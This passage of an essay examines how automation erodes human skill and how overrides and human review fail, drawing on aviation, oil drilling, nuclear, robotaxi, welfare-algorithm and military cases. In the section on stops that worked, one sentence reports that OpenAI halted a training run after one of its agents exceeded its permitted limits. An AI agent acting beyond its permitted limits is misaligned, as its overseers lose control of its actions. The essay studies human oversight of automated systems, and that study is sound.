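Bainbridge noted that when experienced plant operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored for years may become a beginner again. Bainbridge expected knowledge to decline too, because people most easily remember what they use often.

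Evidence from flying suggests that physical skills fade more slowly than mental ones. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues tested pilots who had not flown for four months. The pilots still handled the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and doing mental calculations. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to automation show a similar pattern. It tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

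The pilots mostly kept to their course, height and speed when they flew by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted height.

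Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that reports instrument faults and introduced three faults. With one exception, every pilot remarked each time that something was wrong, so nearly all of them would have passed a test that checked only whether they noticed a fault. But when the altimeter lagged, only 69 per cent checked the other altimeters, and 75 per cent strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed indicators were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Half resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others set off between four and thirteen.

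About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. The same correlations would appear if some pilots concentrate less than others on everything, including the automation. The pilots had not taken the same tests years earlier, so the study can show which skills were weak but not how far they had declined.

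*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides a before-and-after comparison, which Casner's study lacks. It covers four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

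The clinics had no comparison group that never used the software, so different patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors also still did every examination by hand, and the software helped only with noticing. If a few months of such help made experienced specialists worse at noticing, Ruth's hospital should worry about the effect of ten years of green ticks.

### Air France 447

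The test with false airspeeds resembles a real accident. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and two co-pilots had to fly the Airbus by hand. In their final report in 2012, France's air accident investigators, the BEA, found that the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and that the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot referred to it. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

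The co-pilots had noticed the problem immediately, and their controls worked. According to the BEA, neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They may therefore never have acquired the skill they needed, which is worse than having lost it. Bainbridge had feared something similar, because she thought that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators and that later generations would not have those skills.

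The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and returned when the nose came down, so lowering the nose, the right action, could seem to make matters worse. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but they knew they were being tested and had not just spent hours crossing an ocean at night.

### The safety driver in Tempe

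On the night of 18 March 2018, someone with a job like Nadia's was supervising one of Uber's automated test cars when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to stop it from braking hard for false alarms. The car began to slow down and sounded a warning with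 0.2 seconds left, which is less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in the 129 studies.

The safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The problem was her inattention, since nothing suggests that she had forgotten how to brake.

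Uber had removed two other protections. Whenever its own system was driving, it disabled Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

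Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She is only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could have put the phone away. But Uber gave her a task that people are known to do badly, and removed the colleague and the automatic braking that might have compensated.

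### Keeping people ready

Some of these losses are avoidable. The 747 pilots had learned their hand skills very thoroughly, and those skills survived years with little practice. In the takeover experiments, drivers took over about a second faster if they had done it once before. Obeying a rule against holding a phone could save them more time than that.

Giving people part of the work also holds their attention. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' minds wandered 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, 11.7 per cent when they steered by hand with computer guidance, and 6.9 per cent when they steered without it. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was ruled out. She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present.

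Practice helps only if it resembles what will go wrong. Seven of the Boeing 747 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues think that such training may be limited to a few familiar failures. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and giving trainees problems that only the trainer knows about. Wolfe's group had some success with a similar idea, using short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback to help volunteers keep finding targets when these became rare again.

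A car can also watch its driver. Liang and colleagues report that the driver's posture and gaze are among the best-established predictors of takeover time. They propose that a car should use such signals to decide how early to ask for help:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies reviewed, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and the average suggested buffer was 6.00 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels about 264 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds, so it would have to recognise trouble that far ahead. That is feasible for the end of a motorway, but not for a hazard that the car misidentifies until the last second, as in the Tempe crash. Monitoring the driver can still help in such cases if the car or a supervisor reacts as soon as the driver looks away. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began to monitor its drivers in real time.

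Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training. Ruth could check twenty orders a day by hand before seeing the software's answers, which would take an hour at three minutes an order. That would keep her familiar with normal doses but give her almost no practice in catching overdoses, because real orders hardly ever contain one. The hospital would have to invent orders with overdoses for her to practice on.

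## Override mechanisms that failed when first needed

However well Ruth practises, she can hold an overdose only if her button still locks the cabinet. The wards notice within minutes when the dispensing software breaks down, because their orders stop coming, but nobody notices when the wire behind Ruth's button corrodes, because she rarely presses it. Engineers call this kind of hidden fault a *dormant* or latent failure. It can last for years in a standby device, since only an emergency or a test reveals it.

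A device can also work perfectly the day before an emergency and fail because of the emergency. Ruth's ability to hold an order was "finkish" when the server crash cut her link, because she lost the ability just when she needed it. It was "masked" when 400 harmless warnings hid the one that mattered, because she could still hold the order but didn't know she needed to. Real accidents include all these failures, sometimes in the same machine.

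### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The crew's override for this emergency was a blowout preventer weighing about 400 tons, which sat on top of the well on the seabed. Some of its parts could close around the drill pipe. The last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades meant to cut the pipe and seal the well. The crew could close the blades with a button. If an explosion cut off the rig's power, communications and hydraulic pressure, a "deadman" system was supposed to close them automatically.

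The US Chemical Safety Board's report on the failure, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), explains that BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which supplied the rig, required two barriers against a blowout. They counted the open preventer as one, assuming that the crew or the emergency systems would close it in time. The National Academies' *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) calls this trust misplaced. A 2009 study had estimated that such preventers were 99 per cent reliable, but a 2002 review of workshop tests found that only three of six could have cut their pipe under the pressures expected in use.

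Oil and gas were already reaching the rig at about 9.43 p.m., when the crew closed a rubber seal around the pipe. The seal leaked, so about four minutes later they closed a pipe ram, a stronger seal, which held. But the gas already above the blowout preventer kept rising and exploded at about 9.49. A crew member then pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the preventer's blades and released the rig from the well. Nothing happened, probably because the explosion had cut the lines to the preventer.

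That left the deadman system, which had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, either of which could close the blades. The blue pod was dead because faulty wiring had drained one of its batteries. In the yellow pod, someone had wired a valve's two coils to oppose each other instead of working together. A battery there had also run down, so only one coil got power, and it opened the valve. Replacing that battery would have powered both coils and disabled the valve.

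The CSB concludes that the blades probably did close, but that the pipe had buckled to one side and lay partly outside them. The blades punctured the pipe instead of sealing the well, and the oil began to flow again. The CSB's preferred explanation is that closing the pipe ram, which had briefly shut the well, bent the pipe by leaving much higher pressure inside it than outside. Other investigators have proposed different causes, or suggested that the blades closed only two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered them. The CSB cannot rule out all of these.

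Nobody had found the wiring faults because the weekly tests closed the blades through a low-pressure valve, while the emergency systems used a separate high-pressure valve. No regulation required a test of the deadman system. A 2003 study for the offshore regulator had warned that if this kind of system broke, "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed". The manufacturer sold a battery monitor, but the rig didn't have one.

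Even a test of the whole deadman system could have missed the faults. With fresh batteries, the blue pod could have closed the blades while the yellow pod's valve stayed shut, and the test would have looked successful to the crew. The CSB says testers must test each of the system's four control computers separately. Testing the blades themselves would have been even harder, because cutting pipe can damage them. Testers normally cut pipe at the surface, where it is straight and under tension.

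The blue pod's ability to close the blades was absent, and nobody had detected this. The ability to close them from the rig was finkish, because the explosion that made closing them necessary also removed the ability. The blades' ability to seal the well was masked, because they could have cut a centred pipe but the bent pipe got in their way. This last label is disputable, because the preventer was not designed to cut off-centre pipe, and one could equally say it never had the ability to seal a well in that condition. The yellow pod fits none of these labels, because it worked only as a result of a second fault.

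### The trim wheel on Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. Pilots could override it with two cutout switches, which disconnected the tail's electric motor, and then adjust the tail with a hand-turned wheel. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing told pilots to use this procedure and, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The procedure therefore assumed they could turn the wheel.

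On 10 March 2019, less than a minute after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, its left airflow-angle sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. MCAS relied on the faulty left reading and pushed the nose down. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit recording, which indicates that the pilots agreed at 05:40:37 UTC to cut power to the electric trim. About half a minute later, they seem to have pulled out the handles on the manual trim wheel. Both strained to turn it and said it wasn't working.

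The automatic throttle was also responding to the faulty sensor and failed to reduce thrust. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft accelerated towards 340 knots. As it sped up, the air pressed harder on the tail. The pilots were also pulling back on the control column to keep the nose up. *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* explains that this put more load on the tail and made the trim wheel harder to turn. Near the end they apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed at 05:44. All 157 people on board died, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019).

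A mechanic can check the switches and wheel on a parked aircraft and find nothing wrong, because no air is pressing on the tail. Some people did know about the problem, though. Boeing's procedure expected pilots to counter MCAS with the electric trim buttons. AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022) reports that American investigators thought this would have kept the forces manageable, even after the pilots cut the power. The Americans also criticised the Ethiopian investigators for not examining whether the crew understood how speed affects the force needed to turn the wheel.

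The Ethiopian final report calls the dive "unrecoverable" and blames only Boeing. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) says French investigators have joined the Americans in criticizing that report. Even if the critics are right, the override worked only for pilots who performed its steps in the right order and controlled their speed while a false stall warning shook the control column.

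The pilots' ability to trim by hand was masked. The wheel was intact and would have turned at a lower speed, but the air load blocked it. The cutout switches complicate this classification because, although they worked as intended, they also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, which could have moved the tail without the wheel. The first step of the override removed the pilots' best means of undoing what MCAS had already done. Their ability to trim electrically was therefore finkish, although the remedy, not the sensor fault, took it away.

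### The breakers at Salem

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the power that held the control rods out of the reactor core ran through two circuit breakers. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop and shut the reactor down. The protection system could open the breakers automatically, and the operators could open them by hand. Only the manual shutdown was an override in the sense used here, but both were standby devices that had to work on demand.

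Each breaker had two release mechanisms. An automatic signal triggered only the *undervoltage* release, which opened the breaker when its voltage was cut off. The manual switch triggered this release and also energised a separate *shunt* coil. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Evaluation*, a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that the safety analysis relied on the undervoltage release and not on the shunt coil.

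On 22 February 1983, during the start-up of Unit 1, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later the operators, who had seen the water levels falling, shut the reactor down by hand. On 25 February both breakers failed again, and the operators shut the reactor down after 25 seconds. The shunt coils worked both times. The reactor was at no more than 20 per cent power when each event began.

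After the first event, reviewers concentrated on why the operators had stepped in, and missed the failure of the breakers. The plant's staff discovered it on 26 February, when they rechecked a computer printout after questions from the NRC. The operators had acted so quickly that it was easy to overlook the failure of the automatic shutdown.

Dircks attributes the failures mainly to wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The plant had no preventive maintenance programme for these breakers from the time they were installed. It tested each breaker's undervoltage release every two months and exercised the breakers weekly with the shunt coil, but the NRC staff judged this testing ineffective. They also suspected that frequent operation had contributed to the wear, so more tests would not necessarily have made the breakers safer. There had also been warnings when a breaker on Unit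 2 failed a test in August 1982 and when one failed to open during a real shutdown in January 1983.

The automatic shutdown was absent and undetected. "Absent" fits better than "masked" because the friction holding the latches had built up through age and neglect. The low water level did not cause it, and the breakers would have been just as likely to stick in a test that morning. The argument for "masked" is that the manufacturer found a release still had enough force once it was lubricated. "Absent" is also a little strong, because the shutdown worked on some days, though nobody knew which, and both breakers had opened properly on 20 February.

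### Waymo's remote helpers in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the remote "fleet response" agents who handle these requests. These agents can correct a car's choice when nobody is inside to do so.

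The arrangement depended on only a few cars needing an answer at once. Waymo told Reuters that it had set up the confirmation process during early deployment and was adapting it to its current fleet size.

During the power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests, which created a backlog and added to the congestion. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a later hearing, city officials heard that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge in requests had also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

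Ordinary service could not have revealed this weakness, because it rarely involves so many simultaneous requests for help. If ten agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can handle 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, and their record will look excellent. But if 60 arrive each minute for ten minutes, 400 cars will be waiting at the end, and the last will wait another 20 minutes for an answer. Repeatedly testing one car at a time would not reveal this delay.

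The agents' ability to help was masked, much as the flood of warnings masked Ruth's. They were as competent as the day before and would have answered any car that reached them. But this describes only their ability to help a single car. Waymo had never been able to help every car at once, so that ability was absent rather than masked. Whether the failure is better described as a masked ability or an absent one depends on what the company had promised. For a city planning for an earthquake, the important ability is the one Waymo lacked.

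The evidence here is also more limited than in the other cases. It comes from Waymo, news reports and a hearing, and it doesn't show how many agents were on duty or how long a typical car waited.

### When the emergency disables the override

Salem's breakers failed because of wear unrelated to the falling water level. In the other three cases, the event that made an override necessary also at least partly caused it to fail. The explosion cut the lines to the blowout preventer, the faulty sensor helped make the trim wheel too hard to turn, and the power cut made hundreds or thousands of intersections difficult at the same time.

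This difference matters for testing. If wear leaves Ruth's button broken on one day in a hundred, regardless of what the server is doing, the button will fail in about one server crash in a hundred, and the hospital can reduce that figure by testing and repairing it. If instead the button works every day but a crash always cuts its link to the cabinet, it will pass every test done while the server is running and fail in every crash. To find that fault, the hospital would have to crash the server on purpose, with the cabinet empty.

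A spare button wouldn't help if it used the same server as the first. Salem had two breakers in case one failed, but both had been neglected in the same way. The NRC's later analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, assumes that if one breaker fails, the other will fail too about one time in five. The shunt coil was a better backup because it worked differently. It needed power to open the breaker, whereas the undervoltage release opened it when power was lost.

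After the accident, the NRC had the automatic signal connected to the shunt coil as well. The NRC's *Issue 75* also lists a requirement to test each release mechanism independently, so that one could not hide the failure of the other. At a meeting the NRC recorded, W. Kerr asked how a second kind of shutdown system would address a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. The question is fair because a plant that neglects one mechanism may neglect the other. But the second mechanism still gives some protection, since dirt that jams a latch will not necessarily stop a coil.

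Designers can also make the damage itself trigger the protection. The deadman system was designed to close the blades when it lost contact with the rig. Ruth's cabinet could likewise lock whenever it lost contact with the server. A crash could then no longer send out an overdose, but it would also delay every urgent antibiotic. Stopping was not always safe in San Francisco either, where a car that stopped to wait for an answer could block an ambulance. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the demand on the agents but gives them fewer chances to catch a wrong decision.

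### Stops that worked

Investigators usually write only about overrides that fail, so these cases cannot show how often overrides fail. Several stops worked even in these accidents. Salem's operators shut down the reactor twice. On the Deepwater Horizon, the pipe ram held back the well for a few minutes, and on the Ethiopian aircraft, the cutout switches disconnected the motor that MCAS was using. In September 2026, OpenAI reported stopping a training run after one of its agents exceeded its permitted limits.

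Salem is the best evidence that a person can be a valuable backup. According to a worst-case analysis that the NRC staff reviewed, the operators had about a minute and a half to trip the turbine and keep the reactor's pressure within its design limits. After walking through the control room, the staff judged that the operators could do everything necessary in less than half a minute. The Ethiopian pilots also acted but could not turn the wheel, whereas the Salem operators had controls close at hand, indicators that showed what was wrong, and a shunt coil that did not depend on the failed release.

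A successful stop is good evidence only that the mechanism will work again under similar conditions. In June 2003, during an emergency disconnect on the Deepwater Horizon, the blades in the blowout preventer cut a pipe 6⅝ inches wide, which was wider than they could reliably cut according to the manufacturer's guide. Seven years later, the same type of blades failed on a pipe 5½ inches wide, which was well within their rating but bent.

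## Human review that existed mainly on paper

The pilots of the Ethiopian 737 knew something was wrong but could not turn the wheel, though they tried hard. Office workers who check a computer's decisions rarely have that problem, because their override is usually a menu option that works every time. But they may still be unable to correct the computer if their employer gives them too little time, information or authority to disagree with it.

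*Nominal review* is human review that exists formally but lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. Suppose Martin's hospital now makes him approve every order. He lacks time if he has two seconds for each order, independent information if his screen still shows only the drug's name and the software's green tick, and authority if the chief pharmacist releases every order he holds. But if Martin has everything he needs and spends the afternoon on the phone instead of checking orders, he is neglecting a real review, and a new procedure won't help.

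EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes reviewers who had no authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

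Reviewers can also fail when they have what they need. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, regardless of experience. Their review was real, since they had the images and were free to disagree, but automation bias still weakened it.

A careful reviewer who agrees with a good system can have the same override rate as someone who reviews in name only. Suppose one office's software gets 6 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and a careful reviewer corrects all 6. Another office's software gets 100 in 1,000 wrong, and its hurried reviewer also corrects 6. Both offices have an override rate of 0.6 per cent, almost exactly the rate that Poland's job centres had, but the second reviewer let 94 errors through.

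### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered their answers. The software combined the answers with data such as age, sex and length of unemployment, and assigned a profile that determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, which gave access to very little help, and nobody could appeal. The counsellor could accept the profile or change it, so on paper a human reviewed every decision.

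Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, a figure taken from a 2015 labour ministry document. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a rate of just under 1 per cent, based on early statistics. By either figure, counsellors left more than 99 per cent of the computer's results unchanged.

The counsellors probably did not agree with all of those results. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. We can't infer from these answers how many profiles a careful counsellor would have changed, because an office can find a label useless without thinking it wrong. But satisfaction with the software is unlikely to explain the low override rate.

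Counsellors had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Changing a profile took longer than accepting it, because only a change required a typed justification. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the justifications. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

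The override rate also misses much of counsellors' influence. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, so counsellors had to choose something else. One ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was lacking an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it openly, and some worked around it instead.

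These workarounds show that the computer did not decide everything, but they are a poor substitute for review. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and so could not object to them. A workaround could also do harm, as when the homeless person in the third profile lost access to most programmes.

The counsellors had some unused capacity to change profiles. By the ministry's count, 49.3 per cent of them had changed a profile at least once, so the option worked and about half had been willing to use it. They could therefore correct an occasional obvious mistake, but it is doubtful that they could have corrected frequent ones. Each change takes time from the next interview and may attract a supervisor's attention, so someone who changes one profile in a year may still be unable to change the thirty that need it.

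Human review was even less able to correct faults in the scoring itself. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and liable to discriminate, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to land in the third profile. A counsellor could move an individual single mother to another profile but could not correct the rule that put so many single mothers in the third. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system used, and the government then decided to abolish it.

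### Unexplained flags in the Netherlands

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began scoring applications for childcare benefit with what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model. A high score marked an application as likely to be inaccurate, and a civil servant then had to review it by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servant received no information about why the score was high.

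This claim about the reviewers is Amnesty's own finding, and Amnesty is a campaigning organisation. Two official Dutch findings do not establish what a reviewer saw on the screen. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee condemned the state's treatment of the parents, but it focused mainly on the harsh law and how officials and courts applied it. The data protection authority found that the tax authorities had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in the model.

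If Amnesty is right, the model might flag a mother largely because she is not Dutch. A reviewer who knew this could discount the flag. A reviewer who sees only a high score is likely to assume something is wrong with her application and look for it. A missing signature may then seem to explain the score, although many unflagged families have missing signatures too.

The reviewer could still have asked the mother for her invoices and established that she had paid the childcare centre. The review may therefore have been a real check on her paperwork, but it was only nominally a check on the model, because the civil servants did not know the model's reasons and so could not correct them. They may have been able to clear an individual family, but this could come late. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* says that selected parents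 had their benefits suspended and could face heavy fines.

The scandal also involved much more than the model. Fraud teams investigated whole groups of parents at once, and the authorities demanded full repayment for small mistakes. Giving the reviewers better information would not have prevented either practice.

### Robodebt removed the reviewers

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the government wrote to people and asked them to explain the mismatch. If they did not supply the details, the software spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from that.

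A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim, and would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

A compliance officer who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake immediately. But before the new system, the department carried out only about 20,000 such checks a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department expected the system to make about 783,000 interventions in a year, so officers could read payslips in only a small share of them. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court wrote in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair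 nor legal" in 2023.

Those official findings describe an absence of review more than a failure of it. The department had taken most debts away from its officers, more than it had given them too little time for each one. The student had to do the checking instead, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. Front-line staff had no unused ability to correct a calculation that never reached them.

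The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. Senior officials who knew of this advice could have stopped the scheme before the first letter went out, but they let it go ahead. They were in the same position as Omar, the head of safety who could take Nadia's car off the road.

### Patriot crews and other air defence operators

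Weapons crews may have less time to review a computer's output than a Polish counsellor has. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

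According to the board, the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked the communication links that could have given it a wider picture of the aircraft nearby. The crew had the authority to hold fire, a working control and a little time. But they had almost no independent information for judging whether the radar track was a real missile, and if it had been one, hesitating might have killed them.

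Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) says the battery was in automatic mode and tracking a missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and the system fired. If that account is right, the people involved could not have used their power to stop the launch, because they did not realise that making the launchers ready would also launch the missiles. The US Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the crews worked under a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving them more control.

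In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) looked for the same problem in air defence. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that meaningful control over a particular attack requires an operator to understand the situation, how the system selects targets, and where it goes wrong. The operator must also be able to scrutinise the system's choice instead of over-trusting it, and to abort the attack.

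In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the crew had received repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles and had mistaken the airliner for one. By the Iranian account, the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and the second human check failed because he sought permission to fire but could not reach his superiors.

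It is unclear whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the missile would have needed a human command to launch, so the crew could have spared the airliner by doing nothing. The commander, who said that "one of our members" made the mistake, treated that ability as sufficient grounds for blame. Bode and Watts object that blaming individuals, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, draws attention away from a system that gave the crew so little time and information.

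Bode and Watts also argue that automation has moved air defence crews from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that armed forces have come to accept this as normal. The accidents support the claim about crews' roles better than the claim about what armed forces accept. Bode and Watts chose cases in which an aircraft came down, so they cannot show how often crews correctly held their fire, and the practices of armed forces are only indirect evidence of what those forces consider appropriate. They openly favour a new treaty on autonomous weapons, which is a reason to read their interpretation with some care, though not to doubt the accidents.

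### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers alleged that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

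The Israeli army denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it is lawful.

If the officers are right, the review was nominal because they had too little time and information. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. Checking a person's sex could catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman, so it would not have protected a man who shared a militant's name. An officer might have had full authority to reject such a man as a target but no way of recognising the error. Under the procedure the army describes, by contrast, analysts would have had a real ability to reject targets, and a low rejection rate could reflect honest agreement.

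Later reporting has not settled the matter. In February 2025 the Associated Press quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he had caught a mistake in which an exam list of about 1,000 school pupils was attached to people's files as incriminating evidence. If his account is true, at least one reviewer had the time and source material to correct a targeting system, but it is weak evidence about officers who worked at a different stage of the war or under more pressure. He was anonymous, as were the six officers, so all their accounts remain allegations. The army's statement is also limited as evidence because it is a denial by the party accused.

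### How the law tries to recognise real review

Data protection law has had to distinguish real from nominal human review because some of its strongest rules apply only when no human really takes part. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve".

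The official guidance, which European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, is meant to prevent this. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result. When a person has a right to human intervention, that intervention must also be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and should assess the data thoroughly, according to the guidance as quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

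In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been unable to get an explanation from either organisation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

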